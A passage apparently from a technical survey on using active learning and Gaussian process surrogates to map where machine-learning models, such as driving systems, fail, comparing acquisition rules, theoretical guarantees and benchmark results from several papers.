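An acquisition rule combines μ(x) and σ(x) into one score. Srinivas and colleagues consider two simple rules first. Querying the input with the highest predicted error tends to get stuck at a minor peak. Querying the input with the highest standard deviation explores the whole space, but it wastes queries on places where the error is clearly low. Their *upper confidence bound* adds the two:

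score = μ(x) + m σ(x)

The multiplier m sets how much uncertainty counts. This rule suits a tester who wants to find the largest error.

Finding the extent of a failure region is a different problem, called *level-set estimation*. The tester wants to learn which inputs have an error above the tolerance ξ and which have an error below it. Once the surrogate shows that a scene's error is far above 1 metre, finding its exact value is of little use. The useful queries are near the boundary, where f(x) = ξ.

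Reliability engineers, who estimate how often structures and machines fail, often use the *U-function*, according to Lämmle and colleagues. In its basic form it selects the input with the lowest value of

|μ(x) − ξ| / σ(x)

This is the number of standard deviations between the predicted error and the tolerance. If the prediction has a normal distribution, the input with the lowest value is also the one that the surrogate is most likely to put on the wrong side of the boundary. (Lämmle and colleagues measure the absolute size of an error, which does not have a normal distribution, so they calculate the misclassification probability directly.)

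The *straddle rule* of Bryan and colleagues selects the input with the highest value of

1.96 σ(x) − |μ(x) − ξ|

It uses the same two quantities as the U-function but subtracts them instead of dividing, and the choices can differ a great deal. Take three candidate scenes and a tolerance of 1 metre:

| Scene | Predicted error μ | Standard deviation σ | Upper confidence bound (m = 2) | U-function (lowest wins) | Straddle | Chance that the error exceeds 1 metre |
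|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.0 | −0.20 | 99.997% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 31% |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 12% |

The upper confidence bound picks A, which is almost certainly a failure. Querying A would confirm the failure and measure its severity. That is useful to a tester who has not yet demonstrated any failure, but it adds almost nothing to the map of where failures occur.

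The U-function picks B, the scene whose classification is most in doubt. Querying B would probably settle which side of the boundary it is on. But B's standard deviation is already fairly small, so the tester has probably queried nearby scenes, and the result would mostly refine an already known part of the boundary.

The straddle rule picks C. The surrogate predicts that C will pass, but the prediction is uncertain enough to leave a 12% chance of failure. C is probably far from every earlier query, so testing it would also give information about many scenes around it. It is the query most likely to reveal a separate failure region.

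These choices depend on the multipliers. The upper confidence bound also picks C when m is above 2.2, and the straddle rule would pick B if its multiplier were below 1.5 instead of 1.96. A tester who reports only the rule's name therefore omits much of what determines how widely the search explores.

### Confidence intervals and the most ambiguous input

Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, turned the same idea into a procedure that stops when every candidate has been classified. It starts with a finite list of unclassified candidates. After each query, it computes the interval μ(x) ± m σ(x) for every unclassified candidate and keeps only the part that lies within all of that candidate's earlier intervals. If the lower end of the remaining interval is above ξ − ε, where ε is a small margin of accuracy, the candidate is classified as a failure.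 If the upper end is at or below ξ + ε, it is classified as a pass. The next query is the unclassified candidate with the greatest *ambiguity*, which is the smaller of the distances from the tolerance ξ to the two ends of its remaining interval.

If the procedure used only the latest interval, the ambiguity would be the smaller of μ + mσ − ξ and ξ − μ + mσ, which equals mσ − |μ − ξ|. With m = 1.96, this is the straddle rule, which Bryan and colleagues had proposed as a rule of thumb. Gotovos and colleagues showed that the rule measures this ambiguity.

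In the example, scene A has an interval of about 1.2 to 1.6 metres, and the search adds it to the list of failures without querying it. A candidate stays on its list until the search ends. This saves queries, but if the surrogate is wrong about a candidate early on, no later result can correct its classification.

Many simulators can run several scenes at once, and Gotovos and colleagues also tested batches of 30 queries. Taking the 30 highest-scoring inputs works badly because they tend to be neighbours that would all reveal the same thing. Since σ(x) depends only on where the queries are, the tester can update it after choosing each member of the batch, before any results arrive. Each update lowers the scores of nearby inputs, so the next choice is somewhere else. Batches chosen this way did only slightly worse than waiting for each result before choosing the next query.

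### How many queries the rules save

Bryan and colleagues tested each rule on known mathematical functions and counted the queries it needed to classify 99% of inputs correctly for the two-dimensional functions and 95% for the four-dimensional one. Most of the counts have a margin of 5% to 15% either way.

| Rule | Smooth function, 2 dimensions | Function with jumps, 2 dimensions | Smooth function, 4 dimensions |
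|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Highest standard deviation | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Most likely misclassified | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

The straddle rule needed between an eighth and a fifth as many queries as random testing. The rule in the third row scores inputs by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that ranks them in the same order as their chance of misclassification. This entropy rule did far worse than random testing in two dimensions. Bryan and colleagues explain that once it finds a point near the boundary, it keeps choosing points close by and never explores the rest of the space.

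The U-function, which ranks candidates the same way if the predictions are normal, can favour a scene whose error is already well known. Suppose a fourth scene, D, has a predicted error of 1.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its U-value is 0.1, so it ranks ahead of B, although the tester already knows D's error to within a couple of centimetres. Its straddle score is only 0.02, far below C's. Because the U-function divides by σ(x), a prediction very close to the tolerance can win however small its uncertainty is. The straddle score avoids this by subtracting instead.

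Gotovos and colleagues compared their procedure with the straddle rule on network delays to 1,568 servers and on algae levels in Lake Zurich. The two performed about equally, and both clearly beat querying wherever the standard deviation was highest. The lake test was somewhat favourable to both methods, because its 10,000 "true" values came from a Gaussian process fitted to 2,024 real measurements, so the surrogate's assumptions held by construction. The network delays were real measurements, but the team used 200 of them to fit the kernel before the search began, which is more than a tester with a total budget of 100 queries could collect.

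### Guarantees for a finite list of inputs

Srinivas and colleagues proved a guarantee for the upper confidence bound. Let the *regret* of a query be the gap between the largest error anywhere and the error at the queried input. If the true error function is a random draw from the Gaussian process that the search uses, then with probability at least 1 − α the total regret after T queries is at most

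√(C₁ T β γ)

Here C₁ is a constant that depends on the noise, √β is the multiplier m, and γ is the most information that any T queries could give about the function. Dividing by T gives an average regret of at most √(C₁βγ/T). For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, γ grows only about as fast as (log T)^(d+1), so the average regret goes to zero as T increases. The worst input found so far is at least as bad as the average query, so its error approaches the true maximum. The guarantee does not cover the size of the failure region or any second region with a slightly lower peak.

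For level sets, Gotovos and colleagues proved that their procedure ends after a limited number of queries and that, with probability at least 1 − α, every misclassified candidate has a true error within ε of the tolerance. With ε = 0.1, a scene with an overrun of 1.05 metres might end up on the list of passes, but one with an overrun of 1.4 metres would not. With the squared exponential kernel, the limit is the smallest T for which

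T / (log T)^(d+2) ≥ C/ε²

where C depends on α, the kernel and the list of candidates. Halving ε makes the right-hand side four times larger, so the limit on the number of queries rises by more than a factor of four. The number of dimensions appears as a power of log T, which is milder than it might be but still severe. At T = 10,000, the left-hand side is about 1.4 in two dimensions and about 0.00000003 in ten.

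Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues (2016), in *Truncated Variance Reduction*, later covered both problems with a single algorithm and strengthened some of the earlier guarantees.

Both proofs need a larger multiplier than people use in practice. The formula is m = √(2 log(|D| π² t² / 6α)), where |D| is the number of candidates and t is the number of queries so far. With 10,000 candidates and α = 0.05, m is about 6.6 by the hundredth query. Scene A's interval would then run from 0.74 to 2.06 metres, so the search would leave the scene unclassified even though it is almost certainly a failure. Gotovos and colleagues call their bound fairly conservative and used m = 3 in their experiments, so the theorem does not cover the searches they ran, although those searches worked well.

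The more serious assumption is that the error function is a typical draw from a known Gaussian process. With a standard kernel, such a function is about equally rough everywhere. If a driving system stops correctly in 99.8% of scenes and fails in one small region of the input space, its error function is flat almost everywhere and steep in one place, which would be a very unusual draw. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the kind of failure that a tester most wants to find. Still, Gotovos and colleagues are right that it is "a hopeless endeavor" to estimate level sets from few samples without any assumptions.

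Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) propose querying the input expected to add most to the volume classified as above the threshold, with an extra term for uncertainty. They prove a guarantee about exploration that holds even if the assumed Gaussian process is wrong. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the number of queries grows without limit, so it can't be used to work out how much of the space a search will have explored after 100 queries.

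### Bounds that hold between the candidates

A driving scene can vary continuously, so a guarantee for 10,000 listed scenes does not cover the scenes between them. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) proves a bound that holds at every input at once. It also requires the true error function and the kernel to be *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning there is a maximum rate at which each can change. For example, the car's overrun might never change by more than 0.2 metres for each metre of viewing distance.

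The proof has two steps. First, cover the input space with M balls of radius t and consider only their centres. At any one centre, the chance that the true error is more than √β standard deviations from the prediction is small. Setting β = 2 log(M/α) makes it small enough that the chances at all M centres add up to at most α. Second, every other input is within t of some centre, and none of the quantities can change much over that distance. With probability at least 1 − α, therefore,

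|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √β σ(x) + γ(t) for every x

where γ(t) (unrelated to the γ in the regret bound) covers the largest possible change between an input and its nearest centre. Making t smaller reduces γ(t) and raises β only slowly, because M appears inside a logarithm.

Lederer and colleagues had control engineering in mind, where engineers often know the maximum rate of change from physics. Nobody has an equivalent for a neural network's failures on school buses. Lederer and colleagues also show how to use the kernel to calculate a maximum rate that holds with high probability, but the calculation again assumes that the Gaussian process is right, so it doesn't help a tester who doubts that assumption.

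Lämmle and colleagues found the bound very conservative in a worked example. They report that the ordinary intervals from the Gaussian process were reliable in most of their cases, but this doesn't guarantee that the intervals will be reliable for functions they didn't try. The bound is also only as tight as σ(x), which is small only where there are enough queries near x. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) gives formal bounds on the posterior variance, σ²(x).

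### The effect of dimension

The number of balls needed to cover the space shows why nearby queries become hard to get. Scale each setting to run from 0 to 1, so that the space is a cube with sides of length 1, and cut it into small cubes with sides of length 2t/√d. The centre of a small cube is at most t from its corners, so a ball of radius t covers it. Ignoring rounding, the number of small cubes is

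(√d / 2t)^d

For t = 0.1 this gives 50 in two dimensions, 10,000 in four, about 3.4 million in six and about 10¹² in ten. Lederer and colleagues use a different bound for the same cube, (1 + 1/t)^d, which gives 121 in two dimensions and about 26 billion in ten. Even the most efficient covering of the ten-dimensional cube needs at least 3.9 billion balls of radius 0.1, because each ball fills so little of the cube.

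Increasing the number of balls from 50 to 10¹² raises √β in the error bound only from 3.7 to 7.8 (at α = 0.05), and the bound does not require that many queries. But if the error can change so quickly that a query is informative only within a distance of 0.1, a tester who wants a small σ(x) everywhere needs at least one query within 0.1 of every input. At one simulated scene per second, 10¹² queries would take about 31,000 years.

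The requirement is also stricter than it sounds, because two scenes that differ equally in all ten settings are within 0.1 of each other only if each setting differs by no more than 3% of its range. The tester needs far fewer queries if a result is informative about scenes more than 0.1 away, or if only two of the ten settings affect the error.

The amount of computation grows too. Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026) note in *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* that the work of fitting a Gaussian process rises with the cube of the number of queries, so doubling the queries multiplies the work by eight. Finding the candidate with the highest score also becomes harder with more dimensions, because a fixed number of random candidates is spread more thinly. Their method limits most of the scoring to small "trust regions" along the estimated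 boundary. They also point out that high-dimensional methods commonly assume a simplifying structure, for example that only a few combinations of settings matter. These assumptions are often reasonable, but a failure that occurs only when eight settings each take particular values would violate them.

### Errors that jump

Lipschitz continuity fails if the error jumps. For example, the car's software might recognise a bus at 31 metres and miss it at 30. A remote assistant's yes-or-no answer also jumps when it changes, because there is no answer in between.

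*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) tested the straddle rule on simulations of this kind. In one, a ball rolls over a track with two hollows and comes to rest in one of them, depending on its speed, the friction and the bounciness of the walls. The final position jumps between the hollows, and a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel tends to smear that jump into a slope. With up to 250 queries, the straddle rule did well at first but never reached an F1 score of 0.97 at telling the two outcomes apart. In a simulation of a genetic switch with four settings, no search based on a Gaussian process reached 0.95 in any run.

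Betti and colleagues got better results from a *support vector machine*, which draws a boundary between two classes of inputs without modelling the size of the error. On Bryan and colleagues' function with jumps, however, the straddle rule still needed only an eighth as many queries as random testing, though it took 963, about nine times as many as on the smooth function. With jumps, a Gaussian process seems to locate the boundary less precisely but remain useful for finding failures. A tester who only wants to know that the car fails at short viewing distances may not care whether the limit is 30 metres or 32.

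A search can still get stuck with a different surrogate. With a support vector machine, the obvious rule is to query the candidate closest to the current boundary. On one winding boundary in two dimensions, this rule traced the boundary less accurately than random sampling because it missed whole stretches. Betti and colleagues instead generate candidates all along the estimated boundary and query a well-spaced subset. They acknowledge that this refines a boundary the initial queries already found, and that there is no obvious reason it would discover a separate region.

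That limit matters for local vulnerabilities. If a failure region fills 0.2% of the input space, 30 random initial queries have about a 6% chance of landing in it at least once. In the other 94% of cases, finding the region depends on whether the error measured outside it indicates where it is.

### A failure that gives no hint

Suppose the input space is divided into N equal cells. The model fails in exactly one, which is equally likely to be any of them, and has the same error in all the others. Querying a cell where the model does not fail rules out only that cell, so the remaining cells stay equally likely, whatever surrogate or acquisition rule the tester uses.

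Any search that never repeats a query therefore finds the failure on its first query with probability 1/N, on its second with probability 1/N, and so on up to its last. The average number of queries is

(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1)/2

Random draws with replacement succeed with probability 1/N each time, so they take N queries on average. With 10,000 cells, that is 10,000 queries, compared with 5,000.5 for the best possible search. The best search is only about twice as fast, entirely because it never repeats a query, so a tester who checks each cell once in random order does just as well.

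The advantage of avoiding repeats almost disappears when more cells fail. If m of the N cells fail and their positions follow no pattern, a search without repeats takes (N + 1)/(m + 1) queries on average to find the first failure, while random draws that allow repeats take N/m. For 20 failing cells among 10,000, the averages are about 476 and 500 queries.

A search can need far fewer queries when the failures follow a known pattern. Suppose that 1,024 cells lie in a row, that every cell after the first failing one also fails, and that the last cell is known to fail. Querying a cell in the middle shows which half contains the first failing cell, and repeating this finds it in ten queries. Finding a single isolated failure among 1,024 cells would take 512.5 queries on average.

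Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. If the error begins to rise 100 cells out on either side of an isolated failure, six evenly spaced queries are enough to put one on the slope, and the search can then climb towards the peak. This works only if the rise is large enough to stand out from the noise. *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* notes that active learning provably improves on random sampling when the noise rate is bounded, but that earlier theory did not settle the unbounded case, which may be more common in practice.

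Failures that are far apart in the space can also have something in common. If the car misses every bus whose stop arm is partly hidden, on any street and at any hour, a surrogate can generalize from one result to all the others if it measures similarity by "stop arm partly hidden", but not if it measures similarity by location and time. Much of the skill in setting up a search is therefore in choosing the settings that describe an input.

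Shi and colleagues' method found failures far more often than random search with the same number of queries. The failures must have had some structure that the method could use, because no method does noticeably better than random search on average when failures are scattered without pattern. A search that only matches random testing is harder to interpret, since the cause could be a poor surrogate, too few queries or a lack of structure.

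### Why no method can vouch for every single input

*Conformal prediction* largely avoids assumptions about smoothness. It uses labelled examples to attach an interval to each of a model's predictions so that, for instance, 90% of the intervals contain the true value. The tester does not need to know the distribution of inputs, as long as the examples and the later inputs come from the same one.

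But the 90% is an average over inputs, so it has the same weakness as average error. If stopped school buses are 0.2% of scenes, the intervals could miss the true value in every one of them and still reach 90% overall by covering 90.2% of the rest. A tester would like 90% coverage at each input separately. Lämmle and colleagues say this is impossible without further assumptions about the distribution, citing a 2021 paper by Barber and colleagues, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*.

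The reason is similar to that for the single failing cell. For any input x that is not in the data, we can imagine a second world identical to the real one except in a tiny neighbourhood of x, where the true values are completely different. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the data will almost certainly contain nothing from it and so will look the same in both worlds. A method that uses only the data must then give the same interval at x in both, and to be right in both, that interval must contain both true values. Since the second value could be anything, only an interval too wide to be useful would be safe.

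Without assuming smoothness, a tester can still get a guarantee for a whole region defined in advance. If 59 scenes drawn at random from "stopped buses with the arm out, on residential streets" all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate for scenes drawn in that way is below 5%. That rate is an average, so the region can still contain a smaller one where the model fails. The guarantee also requires random draws. If a search chose the inputs for their high predicted error, their average result does not estimate the region's failure rate unless the tester reweights them by how likely each input was to occur, as importance sampling does.

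## Controlled tests with known failure regions

A search on a real driving system might return 40 scenes in which the car passed a stopped school bus. Those 40 could be most of the failure region or a small part of it, and the tester can't tell which because nobody knows what the car would do in all the other scenes. To measure how much a search misses, experimenters need a test in which they already know every input that makes the model fail.

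The usual way to build such a test is to take a mathematical function with a known formula and treat its value as the error of an imaginary model. The search may evaluate the function only a few hundred times, to simulate a limit on queries to a real model. The experimenters have no such limit, so they can check the search's conclusions on hundreds of thousands of inputs that it never queried.

### Precision and recall of a map

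When the query budget runs out, the surrogate provides a map that labels every input as pass or fail. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 test inputs really fail, and the map marks 2,000 inputs as failing, of which 1,600 really do.

- *Precision* is the share of marked inputs that really fail: 1,600 / 2,000 = 80%.
- *Recall* is the share of failing inputs that the map marks: 1,600 / 5,000 = 32%.
- *F1* is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 46%.

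The map's recall is 32%, so it missed 68% of the failure region. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a map can't get a high F1 by marking only a few inputs that are certain to fail.

These scores depend on whether passing or failing inputs count as positives. Lämmle and colleagues use passing inputs, so precision is the share of inputs labelled as passing that really pass, and a missed failure lowers precision instead of recall. This choice can make a useless map look good. If 90% of inputs pass, a map that labels every input as passing has a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 95%, although it misses every failure.

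### Errors that can be too high or too low

The models in Lämmle and colleagues' study predict a number, which can be too high or too low. A model that predicts braking distance might predict 2 metres too much in one scene and 2 metres too little in another. If δ is the signed error and ξ is the tolerance, the model passes where −ξ ≤ δ ≤ ξ. The search therefore has to find two boundaries at once, δ = ξ and δ = −ξ.

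Lämmle and colleagues fit a single Gaussian process to the signed error and work out from it how likely the absolute error is to exceed the tolerance. If the surrogate's prediction for δ is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then |δ| has a *folded* normal distribution, because the probability of each negative value moves onto the matching positive one. The chance that the absolute error exceeds some level t is

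P(|δ| > t) = 2 − Φ((t + μ)/σ) − Φ((t − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Their acquisition rule scores each candidate by the chance that the map is wrong about it, with a slack ω:

- If |μ| ≤ ξ, the map says pass, and the score is P(|δ| > ξ + ω).
- If |μ| > ξ, the map says fail, and the score is P(|δ| < ξ − ω).

The slack makes the search explore more. Suppose the tolerance is 1 metre for scenes B and C from the previous section, and stopping more than a metre short now also counts as a failure. Scene B has a predicted error of 0.9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2, and scene C has a predicted error of 0.3 metres with a standard deviation of 0.6. Without slack, B scores 31% and C scores 14%, so the search queries B, which is near the known boundary. With a slack of 0.2 metres, B scores 6.7% and C scores 7.3%, so the search queries C. An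 error of 1.2 metres or more is about as likely at C as at B because C's prediction is much more uncertain. Lämmle and colleagues used ω = 0.2ξ in their main tests.

The rule also treats a "pass" verdict as more doubtful than a "fail" verdict. As σ grows, the score of an input predicted to pass can approach 100%, because nearly all the possible errors then lie outside the tolerance. The score of an input predicted to fail can never exceed 50%, and it falls again once σ is very large, because the error would have to land in the narrow band between −ξ and ξ. This asymmetry suits safety testing, where wrongly clearing an input is usually the worse mistake.

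Lämmle and colleagues' stopping test averages this score, without slack, over all candidates. A tester can also require the average to stay below its limit for several rounds in a row. The average serves as an estimate of the map's error rate, and because the true answers were available, Lämmle and colleagues could compare it with the actual rate. The estimate tended to be slightly too high, so the search would stop a little late, which is safer than stopping early.

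The theoretical error bounds remained very conservative even when Lämmle and colleagues supplied the exact maximum rate of change of a one-dimensional test function. The surrogate's ordinary 90% intervals were much tighter, but they sometimes underestimated the error.

### The margin over random sampling

The first tests used eight functions with two to eight settings. Each search started with 10 queries per setting and then chose 50 more per setting, for a total of 120 queries with two settings and 480 with eight. The misclassification rule had an average F1 of 76.5% and a final F1 of 92%. Random sampling with the same kind of surrogate averaged 74.55%, and a version with a separate surrogate for each boundary averaged 75.21%.

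A lead of two points is small. It probably understates the difference at the end of the run, because the average includes the early part, when all the methods have nearly the same data. But it is still far from the results of Bryan and colleagues, whose straddle rule needed between an eighth and a fifth as many queries as random testing. They used different functions and a different measure, the number of queries needed to reach a high accuracy. Random sampling improves slowly at high accuracy, so it can take hundreds of queries to close a gap of a few points there.

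The second set of tests is more realistic because the errors come from trained models. Lämmle and colleagues trained four common types of regression model on noisy values of two functions, and chose tolerances that the models met on 75% to 99% of the input space. The scores below were calculated at the end of the search and averaged over the four model types, with passing inputs counted as positives.

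| Function | Settings | Precision: misclassification rule | Precision: U-function | Precision: random | Recall: misclassification rule | Recall: U-function | Recall: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michalewicz | 2 | 98.5% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Michalewicz | 4 | 96.8% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Michalewicz | 8 | 89.7% | 89.6% | 89.2% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
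| Rosenbrock | 2 | 98.2% | 97.0% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Rosenbrock | 4 | 96.1% | 94.9% | 94.5% | 95.8% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| Rosenbrock | 8 | 94.5% | 92.7% | 92.2% | 92.1% | 96.6% | 96.8% |

Almost every number is above 90%, but these maps may still miss a large part of the failure region. If a share v of the input space passes, the share that the map wrongly clears is

v × recall × (1/precision − 1)

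Suppose that v, the share of the input space that passes, is 85% for the eight-setting Rosenbrock function, so 15% fails. The misclassification rule then wrongly labels 4.6% of the space as passing, which means it misses about 30% of the failures. Random sampling wrongly labels 7.0% as passing and misses about 46% of the failures. These figures are rough because the table averages over four models. The rule misses about a third fewer failures than random sampling whatever the value of v, because v cancels out of the comparison. However, it also wrongly marks 7.9% of the passing inputs as failures, against 3.2% for random sampling. On the eight-setting Michalewicz function, the same calculation gives only about 6% fewer missed failures.

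Random sampling does better still if the tester wants to clear as much of the input space as possible with high confidence. Lämmle and colleagues also drew a cautious map, which clears an input only if the surrogate gives it at least a 90% probability of passing. On the two-setting Rosenbrock function, the cautious maps from both methods had a precision of about 99%, but random sampling's map cleared 93.2% of the passing inputs and the search's map cleared 68.1%. The search had concentrated on the boundary, so the surrogate's predictions remained uncertain in places well inside the passing region.

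With 480 labelled samples for each method, the cautious map had an F1 of 75% on one eight-setting function and 65% on the other, compared with 44% and 52% for the best conformal prediction method. A conformal variant designed to adapt to each input mostly gave infinitely wide intervals. But with random samples instead of chosen ones, the Gaussian process did almost as well on the first function, and on the second it had much higher recall and slightly lower precision. The cautious map's advantage over conformal prediction therefore came mainly from the Gaussian process surrogate rather than from active learning.

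Results on real data were similar. In a test on a public data set with nine features, the search could not create new inputs, so it used the existing example closest to each input it selected. Random sampling improved faster at first, but only the misclassification rule ended close to the score of a surrogate given all the validation data.

### Trust regions for many settings

With 100 settings, a few hundred queries are so far apart that the surrogate's standard deviation is large almost everywhere. Under the straddle rule, nearly every candidate then gets about the same score. Ngo and colleagues found that on many of their problems the rule behaved much like random sampling. Their own method, TRLSE, concentrates on several trust regions, which are boxes that it moves along the boundary:

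1. Place the boxes around random initial queries and fit a separate Gaussian process to the queries in and just around each box.
2. Move the centre of each box to the point inside it where the predicted error is closest to the tolerance.
3. Find the range of plausible errors in the box, from the lowest end l of any 95% interval to the highest end u. Enlarge the box if the tolerance is near the middle of this range, and shrink it if not.
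4. Discard any box that has shrunk below half its initial volume. Put a new one where a surrogate for the whole space gives the highest straddle score, and query its centre.
5. Query the input with the highest straddle score inside any box, then go back to step 2.

Step 3 uses a penalty between 0.5 and 1:

penalty = Φ(|(l + u)/2 − ξ| / s), where s = (u − l)/3.92

and multiplies the volume of the box by 2 / (1 + exp(8 × penalty − 6)), up to a maximum size. Suppose the tolerance is an overrun of 1 metre. If the plausible overruns in a box run from 0.2 to 1.6 metres, its volume grows by about half. If they run from 1.2 to 1.8 metres, the box is almost certainly inside the failure region, and it shrinks to 24% of its volume. If it was still at its initial size, step 4 then removes it.

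In 100 dimensions, a box that covers half the range of every setting contains 0.5^100 of the input space, which is less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth. Nearly all inputs therefore fall outside the box, and their verdicts come from the surrogate for the whole space.

Ngo and colleagues tested TRLSE on eight problems with between 10 and 1,000 settings, some taken from car design. It had the best average F1 on six. On the 1,000-setting Rosenbrock function, its final F1 was 0.42. That is only modestly above the 0.33 from marking every point as above the threshold, since 20% of the space is above it. TRLSE took over seven hours on that problem and random sampling took six minutes, so TRLSE makes sense only when queries are slow or expensive.

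One of the eight comparisons, on a vehicle problem with 124 settings, was unfair to random sampling by design, because Ngo and colleagues raised the threshold until random sampling had an F1 near zero. The plain straddle rule, without trust regions, had the best average on this problem.

### Correcting the surrogate with random queries

*ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) also uses boxes but devotes part of the budget to correcting the surrogate. Its method, ATLAS, keeps some random queries out of the main surrogate's training data. It fits a second surrogate to the main surrogate's errors on these queries, then subtracts the predicted error from every later prediction.

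The tests used three functions with 10, 50 or 100 settings, with the threshold placed so that 5% of the input space fails. Each search had 650 queries, and Gibson and colleagues repeated it 30 times. These are the results for the Ackley function with 100 settings, with failing inputs as the positives:

| Queries set aside for calibration | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 77.1% | 0.163 |
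| 50 | 22.8% | 60.3% | 0.322 |
| 100 | 21.0% | 60.6% | 0.305 |
| 250 | 12.1% | 63.4% | 0.199 |
| 375 | 1.5% | 72.9% | 0.029 |

Setting aside 50 queries for calibration more than doubled recall but lowered precision. Gibson and colleagues explain that the uncalibrated map had high precision because it marked few inputs as failing. The lower precision is probably worthwhile for a tester looking for failures, since a few more queries can expose a false alarm, but nothing prompts anyone to check an input marked as passing. Even so, the best of these maps missed 77% of the failure region. With 10 settings and the same 650 queries, 112 of them for calibration, recall on the Ackley function was 63.6%.

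Gibson and colleagues compared ATLAS with TRLSE and one other method on the nine combinations of function and number of settings. ATLAS had the best recall in all nine and the best F1 in eight. The tests did not include random sampling, so the results don't show how much of the recall depends on choosing queries well.

They also chose the calibration share and some of the method's weights on the same functions that they used for the comparison. On one function they departed from their usual way of setting a weight because it would have cut F1 from 0.54 to 0.20. Nobody could make that choice for a real model, because calculating F1 requires the true failure region. With one default setting for everything, ATLAS still had the best recall in eight of the nine cases and the best F1 in seven, so the tuning doesn't account for most of its lead. (Gibson and colleagues also searched for images that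 fool image classifiers, where ATLAS found fewer than two existing attack methods but usually spread them over a wider range of severity.)

### Many failures and a poor map

Half of the boxes in ATLAS follow the boundary of the failure region and the other half look for inputs well inside it. Gibson and colleagues tested each half alone, with 538 queries left after calibration. On the Rastrigin function with 100 settings, the results were

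| Boxes | Queries that found a failure | Recall of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary only | 1.5% | 16.2% |
| Interior only | 90.9% | 0.6% |
| Half of each | 50.0% | 18.7% |

The interior search found about 490 failing inputs and produced a map that missed 99.4% of the region. The boundary search found about eight and mapped far more. TRLSE had a similar result on the 100-setting Rosenbrock function, where two thirds of its queries found failures but the recall of its map was 0.0%. (Gibson and colleagues ran TRLSE with its published settings and did not retune it for these functions.)

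A tester working with a real system usually has only the first of these measures, the number of failures found. By that count, the interior search would have ranked first by a wide margin. The count is the right measure for showing that failures exist or collecting examples for retraining. It is a poor measure of how far the failure region extends, because hundreds of failures can come from one small part of it.

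### Categories instead of numbers

Many real inputs are easier to describe with categories than with numbers. In 2021, Piratla, Chakrabarty and Sarawagi, in *Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations*, proposed reporting a model's accuracy separately for each combination of attributes. For a model that labels faces as male or female, they chose 12 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person is young or wears glasses. These give 2^12 = 4,096 combinations. An *accuracy surface* assigns to each combination a the value

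ρ(a) = the expected accuracy on inputs whose attributes are a

The roughly 150,000 available photographs average 37 per combination, but many combinations have far fewer. The surrogate therefore has to pool evidence across similar combinations while accounting for how much evidence each one has. If the model is right on 3 of 4 photographs in one combination and 75 of 100 in another, the observed accuracy is 75% in both, but with a flat prior, the standard deviation of the true accuracy is about 18 percentage points in the first and 4 in the second. An ordinary Gaussian process ignores this difference because it assumes the same noise everywhere. Piratla and colleagues give each combination its own Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion, and use two Gaussian processes to smooth the average accuracy and the amount of evidence across similar combinations.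 They choose the next photograph to label from the combination with the highest remaining variance.

They report that this reduced the squared error of the estimates by 80% on average, compared with earlier methods. The score weights every combination equally, so good estimates for common combinations can't mask bad estimates for rare ones. But when a combination has very few photographs, the method also averages in results from neighbouring combinations. If the model fails on only one rare combination, this averaging overstates its accuracy there, and a tester is looking for exactly this kind of local failure. The true accuracy on such a combination is also hard to establish from a handful of photographs, so the failure regions in this kind of test are known less exactly than those defined by a formula.

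Experimenters can get more control by creating the failures themselves. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) coloured a standard set of handwritten digits in ten colours, which gives 100 combinations of digit and colour. They trained one network without any 7s, one without any cyan digits, and one without ten combinations picked at random. A language model then proposed combinations to test, while Gaussian processes tracked where the network failed and sometimes overrode the language model's choice.

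The search worked much better when a whole digit or colour was missing than when the ten missing combinations were scattered. This fits the theory that if ten of 100 combinations fail at random, any search that never repeats a query needs about 92 queries on average to find all ten. But if every 7 fails, a few failures are enough to suggest testing the other 7s.

Removing training data doesn't guarantee a failure, though. A network trained without any 7s will almost certainly get 7s wrong, but one trained on green 5s and red 3s may well recognise a green 3. The scattered case may therefore have had fewer than ten real failures. Martin and colleagues show their results mostly as discovery curves and do not tabulate recall. In the smaller input spaces, replacing the language model's choice with a random one worked about as well as replacing it with the surrogate's.

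They also searched 1,440 combinations of weather, season, background and similar conditions for failures of a system that detects other aircraft. Choosing combinations with the surrogate found failures faster than choosing them at random. But nobody had planted those failures, so the share that the search found can't be calculated.

### How smooth and how small the regions are

Most of the test functions have short formulas and vary smoothly, as a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel assumes. The errors of trained models can be rougher. Lämmle and colleagues observed this in models built from decision trees, whose predictions jump from one value to another. Since a smooth surrogate blurs such jumps, a search that recovers 60% of the failure region of a smooth test function could recover much less of a trained model's. Checking this directly would require knowing the trained model's failure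 region.

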